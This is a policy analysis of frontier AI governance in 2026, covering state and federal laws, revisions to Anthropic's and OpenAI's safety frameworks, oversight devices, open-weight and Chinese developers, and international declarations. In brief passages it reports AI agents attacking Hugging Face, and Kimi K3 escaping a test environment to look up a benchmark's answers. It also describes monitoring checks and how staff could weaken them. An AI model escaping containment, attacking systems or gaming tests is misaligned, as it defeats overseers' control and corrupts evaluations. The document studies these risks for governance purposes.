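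The most serious proposal in Congress so far came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, leading developers would face audits twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

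OpenAI published its own plan that week. It proposed that Congress copy the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states. It also wanted the government's testing center, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

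The order in which federal rules replace state ones matters as much as their content. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress can suspend state laws immediately, while the test methods, definitions and trained auditors that a federal system needs could take years to develop. For example, four years after a 2022 law on cyberattacks, officials had still not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. If a three-year freeze on state laws began in early 2027 and covered Illinois's law, the audits due in 2028 and 2029 might never happen, even if federal audits were not ready to replace them. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement was working.

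By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these plans. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill would need either the signature of a president who opposes new AI regulation or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect before the new Congress meets.

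## Why companies drop safety practices and what makes them last

Even with new laws, much of what a developer does for safety depends on policies that it can rewrite. It can also let a practice lapse without changing the policy. Sometimes executives knowingly give up a precaution because a competitor is catching up. Other times, staff get used to small departures from their own rules until nobody notices them. A fine can deter executives who know they are dropping a precaution, but it does little to change people who believe they are being careful.

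### How practices wear away

A company in a hurry can easily cut back on testing because it can do so gradually. If a developer tests its first model for 30 days and cuts the time by a tenth for each new model, it will test the eighth for only about 14 days, without any single cut looking drastic.

When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company now improved models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, while experts still did some deeper checks. Faster testing is not necessarily worse, since software can do some of the work that used to take people weeks. Outsiders would need to know what the old tests caught that the new ones miss to tell whether the change weakened the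 practice.

Exceptions can also grow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how one did in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could also do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, competitors' behavior helped determine the commitments themselves.

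A practice can weaken when the people who ran it leave or move to other teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. In both accounts, separate senior staff handle areas such as biology and hacking, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. The work may continue just as well, but this arrangement relies more on one executive to notice dangers that span those areas.

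Companies also tend to rewrite a policy when a model approaches one of the policy's thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it published a new policy without that threshold. Companies often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, so the timing does not prove bad faith. But following the rule also starts to cost money at that point.

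A company may never need to rewrite a threshold that is vague enough. One trigger for OpenAI's "Critical" level of AI self-improvement is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this trigger would come too late, that OpenAI has not defined the progress it would measure, and that no outsider checks its judgment. OpenAI also lists an earlier trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but this is no easier to measure.

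### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how gradual drift of this kind led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She called it the normalization of deviance, meaning that people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the violation as normal. In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, applied the idea to frontier developers. They describe four mechanisms:

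- **Production pressure:** deadlines make safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- **False assurance from past success:** people treat the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work between teams keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** regulators and companies grow used to working together, and trust replaces checking.

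Engineers had documented damage to the seals in *Challenger*'s booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

Barkett and colleagues find similar patterns before the Three Mile Island accident and before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had come to rely on improvised workarounds. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

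A record without accidents is weak evidence about the size of a small risk, as it was for nuclear reactors. Suppose a manager thinks a shortened test is equally likely to leave a 1% or a 5% chance of disaster at each release. After ten releases without a disaster, the manager should be only about 60% confident that the chance is 1%, up from 50%, but the whole team would probably feel safe by then.

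Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these patterns in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, health care and rail industries. The evidence about AI companies is much thinner. Barkett and colleagues point out that safety researchers have left and that companies have loosened their published policies, but they accept that companies could be learning from experience instead of drifting. Their three historical cases all ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster.

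Its most useful contribution is a way to tell learning from drift. A company that is learning would change its policies when it gets new information about safety, while one that is drifting would change them after its competitors move and make them steadily more permissive.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaced the single set of commitments with one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but RAND's level 4 security against state hackers now appears only on the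 industry list.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, but only in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the danger under control, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if three rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, even though a race would be especially dangerous then. Anthropic later added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

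Anthropic's main reason for the change was the free-riding problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

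Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has weakened its promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have angered the public and perhaps drawn in regulators, while a report that admits to high risk but defends the release will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports that accompanied them. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them think the old commitment was firmer than it was.

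Their overall view is still fairly positive. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its overall risk every three to six months, including the risks of some internal models. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress.

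The free-riding argument is a good reason not to promise a long pause alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left out less demanding commitments that don't depend on rivals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic also says its old policy led it to build better filters against weapons requests. It had to have those filters in place before launching a model, but it can miss a roadmap goal and still launch.

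The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a change log, which makes it possible to try the test for learning or drift.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest interval between full tests rises from three months to six | The shorter interval led to rushed tests | Less frequent tests, but perhaps better ones |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the relevant risks | Weaker |
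| February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; risk reports and roadmap added | Rivals might not take the same precautions | Weaker limits, more disclosure |
| April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the change log | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not everyone with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted the public version | Some information is too sensitive to share widely | Mixed |

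The record contains both patterns. Competition was the main stated reason only for the February change, but that change was by far the largest. Stated reasons are weak evidence because the company chooses them. For example, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in the same month it first applied that security standard, and outsiders can't tell whether new analysis or the difficulty of compliance prompted the change.

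### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI handles competition differently. Anthropic now starts from a lower set of commitments and promises to do more if its rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a higher set and lets the company do less if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it can then reduce its own safeguards only if it:

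- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI argues that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger to the world once a rival has released such a model. It says it included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the most criticized parts of the framework when it came out.

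OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards are stricter than permission to match rivals, but the limit on overall risk becomes easier to satisfy as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose 10 people a year could use AI to make a biological weapon, and a careless rival's model raises the number to 100. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and added 5 more, the total would rise by only 5%, which the company might not consider meaningful. Before the rival's release, the same 5 people would have been a 50% increase. Requiring safeguards "more protective" than the rival's also does little to limit the risk if the rival has almost none.

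OpenAI would also make these judgments itself. Its internal safety group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are enough. Rivals' conduct could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI formally using the clause or announcing that it had.

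### A framework that slowed its own developer

A company can also keep to a voluntary framework under pressure, as OpenAI did in August 2026. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company did not cite its adjustment clause to avoid the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the company's first model at that level.

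OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published, as were many uses of Astra. New monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work required.

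The framework was not the only reason for the halt, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The rule was weaker than it looked because it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the company could end the halt by deciding what counted as adequate. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed monitoring and isolated test environments among its safeguards, so those practices had survived the first few months. They will be harder to keep when a competitor is about to overtake OpenAI and there has been no recent scandal.

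### Devices that hold a practice in place

A practice is more likely to last if the people under pressure to drop it cannot do so alone, or cannot do so unnoticed. This table roughly assesses six ways to arrange that.

| Device | Who could undo it | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Board duties | The directors, often at executives' request | A recorded vote that could embarrass them after an accident |
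| Internal audit team | The directors, by cutting its budget or replacing its head | Little money, but they would lose an independent source of information |
| Whistleblower protection | Executives or directors if it is company policy; legislators if it is law | Distrust among staff, or a public fight over the law |
| Public notice of policy changes | Executives or directors, unless a law requires notice | Criticism for becoming more secretive |
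| Automated checks | Engineers with access, or executives who instruct them | Very little, unless the system records the change |
| Contracts with outsiders | Executives, by breaking a contract or letting it end | Damages or lost customers for a breach; much less for not renewing |

A board's duties protect safety practices only if the board is strong enough to enforce them. Anthropic's directors must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, but the board's oversight did not keep the promise to pause in place. A more promising rule requires extra approval for individual decisions that rely on the most tempting excuse, that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. Anthropic's executives normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and then inform the board, but if they want to go ahead largely for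 this reason, both the board and the trust must approve.

Directors can enforce a practice only if they know whether staff follow it. An internal audit team can tell them, because it works inside the company but reports to the board instead of the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things such a team could audit: the models, the systems around them, and the way the company makes decisions. Auditing models requires scarce specialists and can delay releases, and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing decision-making is cheaper, and the results stay valid for longer. It is also the best way to find out whether managers have been granting too many exceptions.

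Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when needed. This would protect secrets better than hiring an outside firm for everything, though the chief auditor of a company run by its founders may find it hard to stay independent. They also report that major models come out about every 110 days. With one audit a year, a lapse that began just after an audit could affect three releases before anyone found it, so the riskiest practices need more frequent checks. The paper compares designs and does not measure whether internal audit makes AI companies safer. The EU's code requires signatories to make someone responsible for telling the board whether risk management is adequate, but lets them choose who.

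Whistleblowers can reveal what managers keep from auditors. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include a director if the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy. The company has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic could weaken these company policies, but it could not repeal the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53.

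Protecting employees from retaliation is not enough by itself. In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed proper procedures in overruling them. The paper therefore recommends that companies record each safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the chain of managers trying to meet the deadline. Employees also need enough information to see a problem, so letting fewer of them read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports has a drawback. Once a company openly removes a promise, employees can no longer report it for breaking that promise.

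When a company announces changes to its safety policy and keeps old versions online, critics can see when it weakens a safeguard and trace how an exception expanded. But Anthropic promises only to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect, and California gives companies 30 days after a change to publish it. A rule requiring 60 days' notice before a company weakens a safeguard would give employees, customers and officials time to object, while still letting the company strengthen its safeguards immediately.

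Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Keeping the two separate makes the voluntary policy easier to experiment with, but may also make it easier to weaken.

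Automated checks work even when nobody remembers to apply them. A company's software could block a model's release, or staff access to it, until someone outside the product team had signed the test results. OpenAI's new monitoring system partly works this way. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. People who want to continue therefore have to show that it is safe, whereas the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch were expected to show that it was unsafe.

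But someone who can change the software can also switch off a check or make it less sensitive. At OpenAI, doing so could save a lot of computing power. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any change and automatically sending a record of it to the internal auditors.

A contract gives an outsider a right that the company cannot revoke at will. For example, a contract could entitle a large customer to a refund if the developer stopped testing for dangerous abilities, or allow an outside reviewer to publish its findings. Anthropic's policy allows its reviewers to criticize the company in public as long as they protect confidential information. However, it requires a full review only if a report covers a model above a very high level of ability and leaves out important information. Contracts also expire, so they protect a practice best when they end at different times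 and dropping the practice would disappoint several partners.

### Removing a practice that no longer works

All these devices can also preserve a bad practice. Under Anthropic's first policy, testers had to leave a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. The company later concluded that the science could not support such a precise figure. If a 2023 law or contract had required that margin or the three-month interval between tests, Anthropic might have had to keep spending its specialists' time on them.

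One solution is to make a practice's goal hard to change while letting staff easily update the method. For example, the board could adopt a lasting rule that nobody may use a new model for research until an independent team has good evidence that the model cannot escape its test environment. The safety staff could choose the tests and replace them as models improve, without asking the board each time.

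Broad goals also have a weakness, because a company can claim that almost any evidence is good enough. Anthropic once specified lists of safeguards but now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and it admits that developers may have very different ideas of what is adequate. Unless someone outside the company judges the argument, the flexibility will mostly benefit people who want to release the model.

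Scheduled reviews help companies revise their safety rules based on what they have learned rather than in a panic. If a company reconsiders its thresholds every six months, it has less excuse to rewrite them in the week a model reaches one. It should have to cite new safety evidence for any rule it weakens. Emergencies will sometimes require a change between reviews, but that change could last only until the next review.

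Expiry dates force people to decide whether a method is still worth using, but it matters what happens if nobody decides. If a required test lapses after a year, a company can drop it by doing nothing. The company has a strong reason to act in time if it must stop releases until it renews or replaces the test. It could also run the old and new tests together on one or two models before switching, so that it would find out if the new test missed a danger the old one caught.

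Exceptions to safety practices need to expire by default. A company might let a manager skip a test for 30 days, after which the requirement would return automatically. A second exception would need approval from a more senior executive, and a third from the board. This would leave room for real emergencies but make it much harder for an exception to become normal.

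## Developers outside the main agreements

Even safety practices that a developer maintains for years may not prevent an accident at a competitor that never adopted them. In a hypothetical example, five careful developers each have a 1% chance of a severe accident in a given year, and a sixth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe accident that year is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.9, or about 14.4%.

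| What changes | Chance of at least one severe accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4% |
| All five careful developers halve their risk | 12.2% |
| Only the sixth developer halves its risk | 9.7% |

Even if the five careful developers eliminated their risk, the total risk would fall only to 10%. The sixth developer's risk may also be easier to reduce, since a company that has skipped basic precautions can start with the simple ones.

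The example assumes that the sixth developer's models are powerful enough to cause an equally bad accident. A careless company whose models are far behind the leaders' may pose little risk of a severe accident until it catches up. Real risks are not fully independent either, since one flaw in shared software could cause accidents at several companies.

### Who is missing from which agreement

Most agreements and laws leave out some Chinese companies, some developers of open-weight models, or smaller firms.

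| Arrangement | Who is in it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), Minimax and 01.AI from China | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Every Chinese and European developer, and startups |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer |
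| California and New York laws | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller developers, even if their models are very capable |
| Chinese industry commitments | 17 Chinese companies in 2024 and five more in 2025 | American and European developers |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

The planned Standards Authority would also start without many open-weight developers, and the international network of government testing institutes has no Chinese member. Revenue thresholds exempt small firms that could never afford to train a frontier model. But a small firm can now download a powerful model and train it further, so its revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its product could be.

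These gaps start to matter within months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If a closed model reached a dangerous level of ability in January, an open-weight model would probably match it between May and August, but New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. AISI warns that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

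The gap can be wider on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved attacking V8, part of the Chrome browser. K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

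*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested, based on results like these, that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. It was responding to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had warned that such models could "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI sells closed models that compete with them. But the K3 test did not stay reassuring for long, because three months later Moonshot released a model that was much better at hacking.

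### How practices reach Chinese developers

In China, safety practices spread largely through the state. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state sets rules and standards and backs some of the industry's pledges. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. No US federal agency has an equivalent checkpoint.

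So far, the assessments do little to address catastrophic risks. The national standard that defines the assessments lists 31 risks, in areas such as political content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. An early draft from 2024 also included instructions for developers to watch for AI that could replicate itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The committee that writes these standards has issued separate, voluntary guidance that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

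Chinese industry pledges partly overlap with Western ones. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised through a state-backed alliance to assess models before release and to red-team them. A new version in July 2025 included a request for companies to pay more attention to misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

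In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework as a model for other developers. Under this framework, when a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protections and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, the developer may have to restrict its development or release. The laboratory's tests for these dangers use some of the same methods as American and British ones, so testing methods can spread between countries without any agreement between governments.

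There is much less evidence that commercial developers in China have adopted such a framework. The three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had not published one. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. Some may test without publishing. DeepSeek, for instance, has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but kept the results private.

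Zhang and colleagues propose making registration conditional on a safety framework and on tests for catastrophic risks. Each framework would have to name several thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards the company would add at each. Regulators could start with the Shanghai laboratory's existing tests. This route is promising because companies already have to register, so regulators would not need to persuade each one to join.

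It would still leave gaps. Registration applies to services for the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without registering it. If developers chose their own thresholds, they could make them vague, as they can under California's SB 53. But Chinese regulators can act quickly when they see a danger. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns.

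Zhang and colleagues see signs of global convergence on safety frameworks. Official documents in China, the EU and the United States name similar dangers, but Chinese companies have published much less about what they do to prevent them.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot, a Beijing company, described a safety practice in unusual detail when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during the later stages of training, and traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept general coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

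Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a short hint, the finished program, and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

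Training without the cuts had raised K3's score by about 57 percentage points. The cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain, though they doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

An attacker could also make up for the cuts by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve 1 − 0.19², or 96%, in six attempts, more than the uncut version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but they are easy to make. The attacker could also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

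Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of AI hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule stops an open-weight developer from being the first to release a dangerous ability. But it lets open models become more dangerous as long as closed ones do so first, and the public can download an open model and use it without the monitoring that comes with a closed one.

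Moonshot may not have made the cuts only for safety. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Outsiders can still learn from the comparison Moonshot published, and Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same one. Running the later stages of training twice would cost them much more than writing a policy, but it would show whether a safeguard works.

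### What works once the weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the copies others download. Anyone can remove the filters, retrain the model or keep using it after the developer withdraws it. Only some safety practices still work once the weights are public.

| Practice | Does it work for open-weight models? |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Yes, if testers also try the model without filters and after further training |
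| Releasing in stages | Yes, but only until the weights are public |
| Removing dangerous training data | Partly, because further training can put the knowledge back |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Weakly, because users can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring use and banning accounts | Only on servers run by the developer or another company that agrees to do it |
| Withdrawing or repairing a model | No, because old copies remain in use |
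| Protecting weights from theft | Only for models the developer has not released |
| Containing agents and reporting incidents inside the company | Yes |

Open-weight developers can adopt several of the most urgent practices in full. Their staff use powerful models before release, and an agent that escapes during training can do the same harm whether or not the developer later publishes the weights. They can keep lists of their internal models and report incidents as easily as other developers. A shared standard could require these practices of every developer without favoring closed models.

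Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has few reliable safeguards, so the decision to publish matters more than anything it does later. A closed developer that underestimates its model can add a filter the next day. An open-weight developer should leave a larger safety margin, because users may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities years after release. It should also say in advance which abilities would lead it to keep the weights private.

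Some Chinese developers already delay releasing model weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners it had vetted evaluated the model. Z.ai had no published framework, so the lack of one doesn't always mean that a developer does no safety work. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps first and planned to release the weights within 12 days. During such a delay, a company can watch for misuse and still decide against releasing the weights. But two weeks is barely enough time for one of AISI's standard tests, and leaves little time to act on a bad result.

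Publishing weights also has safety benefits. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that security experts rarely review. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's permission, whereas AISI briefly lost access to closed American models in September. But attackers get the model when these testers do, so testing is most useful if trusted outsiders can start before the weights are public.

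### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two international declarations in late 2026 were meant to bring more companies and countries together. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

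The Paris Call makes some specific promises: companies will have ways to shut down their systems, outsiders will test models "where appropriate", and participants will share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. "Where appropriate" could also let a company decide that no outside test is needed. President Macron's own priorities sounded firmer. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he wanted independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers.

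Mistral's signature extends the agreement beyond the American groups, but it is weak evidence of what Mistral will do, because the company has yet to keep its Seoul promise. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, and a shutdown mechanism on its own servers would not affect downloaded copies.

The shared alerts could be the most useful part of the Paris Call, but their value depends on which incidents the participants consider serious and how quickly they share them. Google, Meta, the United States and China have not joined, so many warnings may never enter the system.

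The Dumfries House Principles are broader and less demanding. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential talks followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that hosts private discussions, published the ten principles on December 4. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for prudence at the frontier, for human accountability, and for a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose staff took part.

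These companies include two that did not sign the White House accord and several that did not sign the Paris Call. But taking part is weaker than making a commitment. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

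Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later quote the principles back at the companies. This works best when a promise is specific. Outsiders could easily see which companies missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, but they would struggle to show that a company had not been prudent. The principles may help people agree on what they want from AI, but they do not yet give developers outside the main agreements a specific practice to adopt.

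### British and UN proposals for global rules

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain planned to promote international AI norms through the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could close the largest gap in the Paris Call.

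A United Nations framework could include even more countries. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Both proposals mention independent checks, but neither is an agreement yet. Countries that disagree about AI may accept only vague wording, so negotiators could start with something narrow, such as a common definition of a serious incident and a way to send urgent warnings.

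A global agreement also needs to give reluctant countries a reason to join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes access to advanced chips as the incentive. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would check that the rules met a common standard. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. This would penalize countries for staying out, which the declarations of 2026 do not do. Enforcement might be feasible because many of the steps in making these chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

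Belfield warns that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and that the plan would be much weaker if developers could make frontier models with fewer chips. Chinese companies would also have little reason to accept inspections unless the United States offered to sell them advanced chips that it now withholds for security reasons.
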